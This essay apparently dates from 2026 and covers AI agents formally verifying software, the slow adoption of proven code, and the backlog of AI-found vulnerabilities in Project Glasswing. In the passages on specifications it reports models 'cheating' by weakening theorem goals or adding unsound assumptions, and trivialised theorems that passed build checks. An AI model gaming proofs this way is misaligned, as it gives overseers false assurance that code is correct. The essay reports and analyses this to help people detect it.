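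The price was also still falling. On seven hard proofs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 worked about 2.8 times faster than Opus 4.8, at 2.5 times lower cost, and was the only model tested to finish each proof in a single session. Lean (2026) quotes Ho in a June presentation: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Ho's claim is believable for a new cryptographic algorithm with a published standard.

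One of the bugs that Ho and colleagues found shows what a proof can add to tests. A function in FrodoKEM, another key exchange method, compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they match and 0 if they don't. It combines the differences into one number $d$, which is 0 only for a perfect match, then subtracts 1, shifts the result right by 8 bits and keeps the lowest 8 bits. If the lists match, the subtraction wraps around to a number whose bits are all ones, and the function returns 255. It correctly returns 0 for $d = 5$, but it returns 3 for $d = 1000$ because the shift should have been 16 bits. A test on lists that differ only slightly would have passed, and the error could make the program return a value that depends on a secret. Other methods can also find such bugs. The SymCrypt team had independently found one of the other defects through testing, and an outside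 audit had found another.

These proofs assume that the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, and hand-written descriptions of some processor instructions are correct. They also don't cover side channels, which leak secrets through things like how long a calculation takes. Microsoft checks for those separately, with less certainty.

Of these projects, the port of CompCert started from the largest codebase. Wang and colleagues moved the compiler's verified core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing the agents. The original had 149,038 lines of Rocq, and the port has 391,963 lines of Lean. The agents used at least 83.5 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models read and write. Nearly 89% of the expert's 1,071 messages were about organizing the work, and only three offered technical direction. Wang and colleagues estimate that CompCert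 itself took several dozen person-years, but the agents could copy from its definitions and theorems and had a working proof of each theorem. The port is therefore weak evidence of how much work it would take to prove a new compiler correct.

The best-known result is Google DeepMind's work on Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how its system, AlphaProof Code, was used. People set the scope, then agents wrote Lean definitions of how an Arm processor and a Linux program behave, and people and agents drafted specifications for Signal's cryptography. About 1.2 million lines of Lean check the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million check that the compiled program follows it. Agents then flagged 1% of the codebase for people to look at again. If "codebase" means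 the Lean text, people still have about 65,000 lines to read.

All of this took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The proof is meaningful only if about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description are correct, and it assumes that the low-level cryptographic components work, as Libnanews' *Signal* explains. It covers Signal's core library, not the whole app. Google did not disclose the cost, and earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation made the analysis faster, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

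Some verification is still hard. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used agents to prove 22 theorems about parts of the decoder in liblzma, a compression library. One function took 1,595 agent sessions. The work also exposed a flaw in the decoder, which on empty input does something the C language leaves undefined.

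| Program | Code | Proof | Time and people | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | about 10,000 lines | | 20 person-years | |
| SafeJIT | 6,500 lines of C | 485,000 lines of Lean | 4 weeks, one researcher | about 8.5 billion tokens |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines of Lean, including specifications | about a week of agent time and a few days of review for each new algorithm | a few dollars per line of Rust |
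| CompCert port | 149,038 lines of Rocq | 391,963 lines of Lean | 6 weeks, one expert | at least 83.5 billion tokens |
| Signal's library | compiled Arm program | about 6.5 million lines of Lean | 4 weeks | undisclosed |

The three programs that agents proved correct from scratch are still small, and none comes near the 500,000 lines that the essay treats as a practical limit. They also mostly avoid concurrency on a single machine, which the essay considers an unsolved conceptual problem. The multicore version of seL4 is still unproven for that reason, and Aeneas doesn't support concurrent code.

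### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof covers one version of a program, and every new feature can break it. Repairing the proof may eventually cost more in total than writing the first one, since a popular program changes constantly. Repairs also suit AI agents, because they can learn most of what to do from the old proof.

Wang and colleagues tested this with the two versions of CompCert. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time on each version and told it to make the compiler produce faster programs without losing the correctness theorem. On a set of 29 small programs, its Lean version produced code that ran 11.7% faster than the original compiler's, and its Rocq version produced code that ran 2.3% faster. In Lean, the agent designed and proved three new optimizations without human help. The Lean compiler takes about twice as long as the original to compile programs, but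 that was already true before the agent started. The experiment shows that an agent can substantially change a verified program and repair the proof as it goes, but with one attempt on each side, it can't show that Lean is better suited to such work.

### Deciding what to prove

The DeepMind team's main lesson was that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and it reported that most of its effort went into specifications. Amdahl's law applies here, as it did to the research speed-up in the previous section. If specifications take more than half the effort, even proofs that took no effort would less than double the speed of the whole project.

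The CompCert port shows the same pattern, even though its specifications already existed. About 59% of the recorded tokens went into checking and repairing the translated definitions and theorem statements, and about 27% went into rebuilding the proofs. Wang and colleagues suspect they did more checking than necessary, since the last error with wide consequences turned up in the third of eleven rounds of review, though they couldn't have known that at the time.

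Trying to prove a theorem reveals when its statement claims too much, because the proof gets stuck, but a statement that claims too little can still be proved. One theorem about floating-point numbers lost two of its assumptions in the move to Lean. The agents could not prove it and eventually constructed a number for which it was false. In the first review, the auditing agents found 1,091 theorems whose statements had become `True`, which is trivial to prove. The code containing them had passed its build checks.

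People would probably have found many of those empty theorems later, when another proof tried to use one and got nothing from it. The top-level theorem doesn't get this check, because no other proof relies on it. Ho and colleagues report that models still try to "cheat" by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goal, so people have to read the final statements carefully. Someone who looks only at whether the checker passed could easily miss a weakened top-level goal.

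SafeJIT's proof went through even though its first model of the machine was wrong in two ways. The model left out the temporary copy of recent instructions that processors keep. A program that writes new instructions has to clear that copy, or the processor may run old ones. The engine asked Linux to clear it but didn't check whether the request had succeeded, so it would have carried on after a failure. The model also assumed that Linux places all of a program's memory below address $2^{38}$. Some machines can use addresses up to $2^{56}$, and the engine stores addresses in 48 bits, so it would have cut off the top of a long address and accessed the wrong memory.

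Neither bug was found until Ebner asked an agent built on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions. It found both within minutes. After the agents corrected the description of the machine, the proofs failed at the code that needed fixing. One agent had written both the proofs and that description, with the same optimistic assumptions that had gone into the engine. When AI writes the program and the specification, one misunderstanding can end up in both, and the checker will then confirm that they agree. This is probably the most serious way AI-written specifications could give people false security. A second model helps, as it did here, but models trained on much the same text may share some mistakes.

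People write bad specifications too. The essay cites a 2024 paper that found 10 specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library with components in Firefox, Signal and OpenSSH. It said two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM and the third was in a proof that the documentation described as complete. CE Labs, which develops libcrux, had said shortly before that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. The two were in a public dispute at the time, and this is Symbolic Software's account.

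The better projects check their specifications in several ways. Ho and colleagues copy the published standard into Lean almost line by line, so that a reviewer can compare the two. They run the specification on the official test cases, which is possible because Lean specifications can be executable, though slow. They also prove general facts about it, such as that decrypting a message undoes the encryption. DeepMind put two old, already repaired bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and in both cases its system proved that the altered version was insecure. That is good evidence that the specification isn't empty, at least for those two bugs.

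Most of these checks need something to compare the specification with. Cryptography has public standards, and CompCert had its own earlier version. A hospital's record system or a water plant's control software usually has neither. The essay gives the example of COBOL, an old language still common in banks and government. The original programmers have often moved on, and each vendor's version of the language behaves differently. AI can read such code and describe what it does, but the description would include the bugs, so somebody who knows the hospital or the bank would have to decide which behaviour was intended.

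Some specifications require far fewer decisions. The requirement that a program never touch memory it shouldn't is nearly the same for every program, and the essay attributes about 70% of security vulnerabilities to violations of it. The proofs of SafeJIT and liblzma establish roughly this property, so agents could try to prove it for a great deal of old C code without anyone writing down what the code is for. Rewriting the code in a language like Rust gives much of the same protection without a proof, but Ebner points out that this does not help with a just-in-time compiler, because the dangerous instructions are in the compiler's output. The remaining vulnerabilities include faulty login checks and leaked keys, and to rule those out someone still has to state who should be able to log in and what has to stay secret.

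## How long proven software takes to come into use

Before a proven program protects anyone, people have to accept it into a product, adapt it, ship it and install it, and any of them can refuse or be too busy. The wait varies widely. One proven encryption routine reached Firefox users about eight months after its proof, while seL4, proven in 2009, still has only specialist users.

### The steps between a proof and its users

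| Step | Who decides | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Maintainers of the library or product | Rewriting in the house style, but not the decision to trust the code |
| Integration | The same maintainers and their build engineers | Most of the work |
| Performance checks | The product team | Optimizing the code and repairing the proof afterwards |
| Certification | Government bodies and testing laboratories | Paperwork |
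| Release | The vendor | Very little |
| Installation | Users and administrators, or the vendor if updates are automatic | Very little |
| Upkeep | Whoever maintains the proof | Most proof repairs |

Project Everest went through nearly all of these steps. Microsoft Research started it in 2016 with Carnegie Mellon University and the French research institute INRIA to build verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections. Its best-known product is HACL*, a library of verified encryption routines. In *Project Everest* (2026), Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues look back on which parts people adopted and why.

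Maintainers who accept a routine take responsibility for code they didn't write. Verified code has been hard to get adopted because the older tools generate it, and Ho and colleagues report that engineers distrust generated code and worry that product teams could never own or change it. Everest's researchers responded by building a tool that produces C code resembling a programmer's own, with comments and ordinary formatting. The tool even adds unnecessary parentheses, because formulas without them were hard to read and set off warnings. This persuaded adopters, who could review the C in their usual way and maintain it themselves if the researchers moved on. But once somebody edits the C by hand, the proof no longer covers it.

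Integration took more work than the researchers expected. Python's maintainers needed routines that can handle the computer running out of memory, which HACL* had not fully modelled, so the researchers revised both the code and the proofs. AI agents should be good at this sort of work, because the required interface is known and a checker catches mistakes. Everest also built a verified layer that picks the fastest routine for each processor, but no outside adopter has asked for it, since most already had their own.

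Many potential adopters would not have considered verified code if it were slow. AES-GCM encrypts over 91% of secure web traffic, and Everest's first assembly-language version of it was 6.5 times slower than the one in OpenSSL, the popular unverified library. The researchers eventually verified OpenSSL's own design instead. One of them believed for two days that the design was wrong in a corner case before proving that it was right.

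Certification depends on people who work on neither the project nor the product. FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptography, assume a shared library with a stable interface, whereas Rust usually builds a copy of the library into each program. Microsoft's SymCrypt team has found a way to ship its compiled Rust code and keep the FIPS certification, but the method loses some tuning for individual processors. Building copies into programs also slows later repairs, because a fix reaches users only after each program containing the library is rebuilt.

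Changing which algorithm people use can take longer still. Ahman and colleagues point out that the world took more than five years to move to safer methods after attacks on SHA-1, an old method for detecting altered data, became feasible. Better replacements already existed, so faster proofs would not have helped.

### Where adoption was quick

*Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F\** (March 2017) presents correctness proofs for the core of a popular set of encryption routines. The cryptographic library HACL* already existed when the paper appeared. In September, Mozilla announced that it had added HACL*'s version of Curve25519, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, to the test version of Firefox. The code reached the public in Firefox 57, due that November. That was about eight months after the paper, and two of those months were the ordinary wait between a test version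 and a release, which a better prover would not have shortened.

Mozilla added two more routines, ChaCha20 and Poly1305, in Firefox 60. About 17 of the algorithms in NSS, the library Firefox uses for encryption, now come from HACL*.

Mozilla could move quickly because it had very little to change. It copied a handful of files into NSS, and the rest of Firefox went on calling NSS as before. The new code was also faster, at 19,500 key calculations a second against 15,100 for the old code. Mozilla called this almost 20% faster, though throughput rose by about 29%. Mozilla made the decision itself, and most users did not have to decide anything because browsers usually update automatically.

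Even so, Mozilla had conditions, including readable code, stable interfaces and good performance, according to *HACL\*, in Mozilla Firefox* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2018). NSS also has to run on almost every platform. At first NSS used its own branch of HACL\*. In late 2017 Beurdouche asked in *Integration of HaCl\** for NSS to move to the main branch so that it could receive newer verified code, and the developers made the change in NSS 3.35.

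Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which many companies run on their servers, also uses NSS. A proven routine in NSS can reach a Firefox user through an automatic update within days of its release, but the same routine reaches a server only when Red Hat ships the new version and an administrator installs it.

Everest's most useful idea for Microsoft's own products came from Barry Bond, an engineer on the team. In 2018 he noticed that verified parsers, the code that reads incoming messages, could protect parts of Windows that attackers often target. In 2019 the team worked with Microsoft's security staff to choose targets from past vulnerabilities. Since 2021, Everest's parsers have checked the outer headers of every network message entering or leaving the virtual networks of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

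These parsers were harder to introduce than an encryption routine. Microsoft had no written specification for much of the old code, so the researchers read and tested it to work out how it handled more than a hundred kinds of messages. The product teams allowed at most a 2% loss of network speed. They also required a guarantee that the parser never reads the same piece of a message twice, since an attacker could change it between reads. The researchers added this guarantee to their proofs in time for the product deadline.

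The code has run for five years without an incident. About 5,000 lines of specification generate about 30,000 lines of C, and nobody has patched the C directly. Microsoft put the whole verification toolchain into the Windows build system, so any change to a specification regenerates the code. This integration removes the weakness of hand-edited C, but it required an owner who controls the build system, the product and the machines that run it.

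### Where adoption stalled

miTLS shows how much an interface matters. It is an implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and Microsoft and INRIA began it around 2010. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, it has seen little use compared with OpenSSL, partly because programs call the two in fundamentally different ways. Anyone switching would have to rewrite the part of their program that uses TLS. HACL* asked for a few files in one library, but miTLS asked the developers of every application to do work, mostly for the benefit of their users.

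The early miTLS was verified, but its developers never meant it for real use. Everest rewrote it to produce C and proved the part that encrypts the data once a connection exists, but did not finish proving the handshake, in which the two computers agree on keys. From around 2018, Microsoft used that handshake by default in its new implementation of QUIC, a faster way of making web connections. It switched to Schannel, the standard TLS software in Windows, once Schannel supported the newest version of TLS. The switch was not a simple case of an unproven program replacing a proven one, because the handshake Microsoft had been using was not fully proved.

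The work still protected people who have never run miTLS. While TLS 1.3 was in draft, members of the Everest team helped find flaws in the design, including one that let an attacker force a connection back to an older, weaker version. The editors fixed these flaws before publishing the standard, so every implementation that follows it benefits, including OpenSSL. Verifying a design before anyone builds it avoids most of the steps in the table, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that programmers make later.

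seL4 and CompCert are more extreme cases. Kleppmann dates seL4's proof to 2009, and CompCert is about as old. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* finds both mostly confined to a few safety-critical applications, more than fifteen years later. An operating-system kernel is a bad candidate for piecemeal adoption because almost everything else on the machine depends on it. A designer starting a new safety-critical device can build around seL4, but the owner of an existing system would have to rebuild much of it.

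A compiler should be easier to replace, since it reads the same source code as its rivals. CompCert's problem is partly that the programs it produces can run slower, because it lacks proofs for some of the aggressive optimizations that other compilers use. A company making ordinary software notices slower programs every day, while compiler bugs are rare enough to ignore. Safety-critical work is different because a compiler error could kill someone. The recent experiment in which an agent made CompCert's output faster while keeping the proof suggests that AI could reduce the speed problem, if the compiler's maintainers and users accept the result.

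### Companies that verify their own code

Large technology companies can skip several of these steps by verifying code they already ship. Ho and colleagues took this approach with SymCrypt. Microsoft's engineers had written the Rust versions of SHA-3 and ML-KEM as product code, with an interface that existing C programs could call, and the researchers verified that code with very few changes. The program has no adoption lag because users had it before the proof existed, but they still have to wait for fixes to any bugs the proof uncovers.

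Apple has done something similar for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures that should resist quantum computers. It proved that portable C versions match the published standards and that the faster routines for its ARM processors behave the same way as the C code they replace. One of its tools can't handle messages of arbitrary length in ML-DSA, so Apple relies on thorough testing for that case. Amazon's cryptographic library, AWS-LC, which many of its services use, includes a version of ML-KEM with proofs of correctness for the core assembly code. Amazon has proved only that the surrounding C code is memory-safe and that its integers don't overflow.

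Each of these companies manages its own experts, products and system for sending out updates. They also chose cryptography, which a small team can handle and which has published standards to prove code against. Their success is good evidence that a motivated owner can move quickly, but only weak evidence that a water plant could do the same with software from several suppliers, one of which may have closed.

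| Software | Proof | Use | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACL*'s Curve25519 | by March 2017 | Firefox 57, November 2017 | Mozilla |
| Everest's parsers | first paper in 2019 | all Azure virtual network traffic since 2021 | teams within Microsoft |
| miTLS | begun around 2010, C version never fully proved | Microsoft's QUIC from around 2018, until Schannel replaced it | the developers of each application |
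| seL4 | 2009 | a few safety-critical systems | designers of whole devices |
| SymCrypt's SHA-3 and ML-KEM | 2026 | before the proof | Microsoft |

The table understates the time for HACL* and the parsers because it leaves out the time spent developing F*, the programming language Everest used for writing proofs. The first version of F* dates from 2011, and its developers rebuilt it in 2015. A defender starting without such tools would also have had to wait for them. AI is now removing much of that earlier wait, so the steps after the proof will make up more of the total time.

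### Keeping the proof alive

New features and new versions of the proof-checking tools can both break a proof. The HACL* paper *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) describes how matching the features of ordinary cryptographic libraries requires many tedious, repetitive tasks, making the verified code harder to maintain as it grows.

Everest kept changing F* while using it. In 2017 and 2018 the language changed so fast that the HACL* team stayed on an old version, and catching up later took nearly a year. The project also relied on Z3, a program that searches for proofs automatically. Because proofs that passed with one version of Z3 could fail with the next, the project stayed on a 2019 version until it started to upgrade in 2024.

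Proofs can fail for reasons that seem arbitrary, such as a renamed variable, which changes nothing about what the program does but can send Z3's search in another direction and leave it without an answer. Researchers who studied several projects found that between 2% and 5% of proofs were unstable in this way. Everest's rate is much lower after years of work on stability, but the project has about 600,000 automatically proven facts, so even a 0.001% rate would mean about six failures per rebuild. Fewer than 1% of the requests to Z3 take about half its total running time, and users find that these are usually the ones that break.

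Everest could afford this while it had money and people. According to Microsoft's *Project Everest*, a blog post from the project's active years, dozens of researchers and engineers were working on about 600,000 lines of code and proofs, which they rebuilt hundreds of times a day. An open-source library run by a few volunteers can't sustain work on that scale.

AI may help more here than anywhere else in the table. The best-documented small case comes from Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*. Seven years earlier he had proved some memory-copying operations correct in SPARK, a programming language in which the specification is written in the code. The unchanged code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover could no longer prove it. Ochem knew how to fix the problem but expected it to take several days of concentrated work, so he had put it off for years.

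He gave an AI agent the code, the tools and his original blog post about the proof. After a short discussion of strategy and a few hints, the agent repaired everything in about an hour. It spent most of that time running the prover, which costs less to run than a large AI model. He then asked it to make the proof less demanding, and it cut the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120.

Ochem is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which makes SPARK tools, and his example is one small program whose code already included notes on why it was correct. An old proof without such notes would be harder to repair. But Ho and colleagues use agents to repair proofs after frequent changes to SymCrypt and its tools, and the CompCert experiment involved much larger changes. Together, these cases are fairly convincing evidence that proof repair will stop requiring days of a specialist's time.

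Ochem had written his proof himself and had wanted to fix it for years, but it stayed broken because he didn't have the few days the repair needed. With an agent, the repair took about an hour, and he did it. Many maintainers would do the same if a repair took an hour, but somebody still has to notice that the proof has failed, pay for the agent and read any changed specification.

### Whether verification becomes routine

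Kleppmann argues that for most systems, bugs cost the developer less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users suffer most of the damage. AI is making the proofs much cheaper. AI-written code also increases the demand for them, since he would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He expects the limiting factor will soon be cultural, because people will take time to realise that verification has become practical.

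His argument about cost can be written as a condition. A developer gains from verifying a program if

$$sL > C + U,$$

where $L$ is the damage the proof would prevent, $s$ is the share of it that falls on the developer, $C$ is the cost of the specification and proof, and $U$ is the cost of upkeep. Suppose $L$ is \$10 million and $s$ is 5%, so the developer would save \$500,000. If the proof and its upkeep cost \$4 million, verification makes no sense for the developer, even though it would save everyone together \$6 million. If AI reduces the cost tenfold, to \$400,000, it becomes worth doing without any change in who bears the damage.

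That makes the prediction quite plausible for new software. A company that already writes its code with AI tools could also use them to produce proofs, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. Investors seem to think so too. In *The New York Times* in November 2026, Metz lists &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence among the start-ups building AI for software verification, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. He notes that software is much messier than mathematics and that training AI to verify it is harder.

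An organisation deciding whether to install proven software compares the damage it expects to avoid with its own costs of testing, retraining and downtime. If switching would save a hospital \$50,000 and cost it \$80,000, the hospital will keep its old system even if the proof is free. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* expects organisations to remain slow to switch even as AI makes proofs cheaper, though it also counts the cost of verifying large programs as a serious limit. It argues that start-ups and new projects will adapt more easily, but that organisations with old code or critical infrastructure are cautious even about important security patches.

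The same essay raises the problem of unpaid work. Everyone who uses an open-source library would benefit from a proof of it, but its maintainers would do most of the work, and no single user has much reason to pay. Cheaper proofs reduce this problem but don't remove it, because maintainers still have to review the result and answer for it later, which takes attention rather than computing power. Companies did much of the work in the successful cases above. Mozilla and Microsoft had users to protect and staff to do the integration.

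Another obstacle is that proofs are isolated from each other, according to *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* by Galois, a formal methods company. Galois expects AI to make proofs abundant, but the tools don't work together. Researchers have produced dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of how C programs, computer memory and concurrent code behave. A bank could run a verified database on a verified operating system and still have no theorem about the two together, because each proof may describe the machine differently. Galois would profit from fixing this, but its complaint matches the experience of Everest's developers, who chose a single language partly to get one theorem covering all their code.

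A project's culture can change quickly after a security problem. Firefox had been using HACL* since 2017, but Python adopted a large part of it only after a vulnerability recorded in 2022 gave its maintainers a security problem of their own. If AI-aided attacks become common, more maintainers will have the same reason to act, but many will act only after an attack has persuaded them.

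## What AI-found vulnerabilities show about the speed of repair

Installing a patch is usually much easier than replacing a component with a proven one. A patch typically changes a small part of a program, so nobody has to adapt other software or learn a new system. If maintainers and users need months for patches, they will probably need longer for most proven replacements. The exception is a proven routine that a vendor includes in an ordinary update, as Mozilla did with HACL*, because users install it like any other patch.

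In 2026 AI models began finding flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them, which has produced a lot of evidence about how quickly defenders repair flaws.

### Project Glasswing's counts

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Few details of the partners' flaws are public, so the best evidence about the speed of repair comes from another part of Glasswing, Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

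The model flags a possible flaw, and one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it and judges its severity. If the flaw is real, the maintainers get a private report, write a fix and release it. Maintainers can also ask for reports that the firms have not checked.

Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, which it updated on 2 November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, copies part of the 22 May version.

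| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. The confirmed flaws include some that someone had already reported and some that maintainers don't plan to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. The firms have reviewed only about a sixth of what the models found. Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the unreviewed findings may be less reliable.

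Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check, and some of those are probably false alarms. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, counting both checked and unchecked ones.

### What the patched share can show

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) interpreted the May counts as a remediation rate of roughly 6%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that the data were hard to interpret because Anthropic refused to release details.

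Calling 6% a rate makes it sound as if maintainers had failed to fix the other 94%. But the share depends heavily on how recently the reports went out. Suppose Anthropic sends reports at a steady pace for $T$ days and maintainers fix every flaw exactly $d$ days after hearing about it. If $T$ is greater than $d$, the patched share on the last day is

$$1-\frac{d}{T}.$$

If every flaw is fixed 60 days after it is reported and reports arrive at a steady rate, a third of the reported flaws will have been fixed when the programme is 90 days old. The share is lower if most of the reports are recent.

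Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count in May. Most reports were still within its 90-day disclosure window, during which it keeps a flaw's details private so that maintainers can fix it. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic can miss those patches. Anthropic also accepted that the low count reflected a real problem, because the company was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

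By November the early reports were all more than five months old, so the window could no longer explain the delay in fixing them. Even if all 629 known patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of the 1,596 reported by then, and the true figure must be lower because some patches fixed later reports. But 1,129 of the reports Anthropic had sent by May were unchecked, and some won't have needed a fix. It still seems likely that a large share of the real flaws reported by May stayed open for five months.

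The November figure of 12% is a poor guide to the later reports. When VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings in September, about 2,300 reports had gone to maintainers. So more than half of the reports counted in November were probably less than ten weeks old.

Anthropic also reported in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had disclosed by then, and the average presumably covers only those 75. Quick repairs are counted first, so the final average will be longer.

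VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the harshest reading of the November data. It counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. The 217 is probably too low, because VulnCheck also found 442 published CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws) it could credit to Anthropic, and a published CVE usually comes with a fix.

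VulnCheck also noticed that the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates had risen from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, and took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the increase doesn't show that anyone else found the flaws first. Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries. If the unreviewed findings contain a similar share of repeats, the models have found far fewer separate flaws than the headline total of 37,966.

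Maintainers have patched less than 2% of that total. This is a poor measure of how fast they work, because most of the findings are still waiting for a person to check them and have not reached a maintainer.

### The maintainer's delay

Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 150 a week and the number of known patches by about 23 a week. Reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches.

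The curl project, which makes a widely used file-transfer tool, shows how this load affects a small team. The number of confirmed flaws waiting for the next release rose from 13 to 18 in a week, according to its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, then announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports during July. In the autumn, 22 security fixes were waiting for the next version, and one report was serious enough that the project moved the release forward a few weeks, to 14 October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

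Part of the maintainer's delay comes from release schedules. A project can hold fixes until the next release, because each release makes work for everyone who uses the software. It can release sooner when a flaw seems dangerous enough, but doing so for every flaw would mean releasing constantly.

Anthropic's own delay comes from checking the flaws its AI finds. On 8 October it said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project and sends the AI's findings straight to maintainers who sign up.

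Two tests of the findings gave very different results. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes one in which penetration testers, who are paid to break into systems legally, checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm the flaw right away.

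Curl's experience was much worse. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first reports arrived on 5 November. Of the 34 reports VulnCheck discusses, the maintainers rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine.

Curl is probably a hard case for the scanner. Other people had already searched its code with AI, including a security engineer at Trail of Bits who spent a week on it in June and raised 22 issues, one of which had been confirmed as a vulnerability by the time Stenberg wrote. The remaining flaws are harder to find, so a larger share of new reports will be wrong. The penetration testers also looked only at findings the scanner rated as serious, and maintainers have their own rules about what counts as a vulnerability. Most projects would probably get results between the two.

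Even a good scanner adds work for maintainers, who have to read false reports as carefully as correct ones. Anthropic intends OSS Scanner for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which excludes the overloaded projects that most need help. Unverified findings have no 90-day deadline, which puts less pressure on volunteers but can leave a real flaw unfixed for longer.

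Companies that own their code patch flaws much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning and repair tool called Claude Security, its business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference mostly to these companies fixing their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

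AI can write patches as well as find flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many of the project's partners now use Mythos Preview to write them. This should speed up repair where writing the fix is the slow part, but it helps less where fixes wait for a volunteer's review. An overloaded maintainer also has less time to consider a formally verified replacement, even though one might end a whole class of reports.

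### The user's delay

Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and Anthropic warns that this doesn't mean users have widely installed the fix. Early on, Glasswing found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but many of those devices will be safe only after their manufacturer puts the new library into an update and the owner installs it.

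The best current data on this second delay come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable (2026). Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* (2026) reports that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. Organisations should be fixing these flaws first, so others probably take longer to fix.

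Organisations also had 45% more critical flaws to deal with than the year before. If they had repaired the same number as before, the share repaired would have dropped from 38% to about 26%, which is what happened. The two figures may not cover exactly the same flaws, but the match suggests that organisations have a roughly fixed capacity for installing patches, and that extra patches mostly add to the backlog.

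Vendors will release many extra patches. Microsoft's monthly security update fixed a record 206 vulnerabilities in June 2026 and then 622 in July, according to CyberScoop (2026). Verizon's data probably mostly predate this increase. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told IT Brew (*Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*) that patching is "really, really difficult" for many providers of critical infrastructure. She considers it an open question how much AI-aided discovery will help organisations with fewer resources.

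In the first section's toy calculation, better flaw-finding always helps the attacker if the chance $q$ that a machine has installed an available patch is one half or lower. Verizon's 26% repair rate, though well below one half, understates $q$ because an organisation that has patched 95 of its 100 machines has not fully repaired the flaw. How much higher $q$ is can't be worked out from the Verizon figures. For a browser that updates itself, $q$ is probably close to one within weeks.

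Standard disclosure rules give slow users little time to patch. When maintainers release a patch early, Anthropic waits about 45 days before publishing details of the flaw. That is close to the median time to patch, so about half of patch installations would still be unfinished when the details come out. Attackers may not need to wait for the details, because they can often work out the flaw from the public fix.

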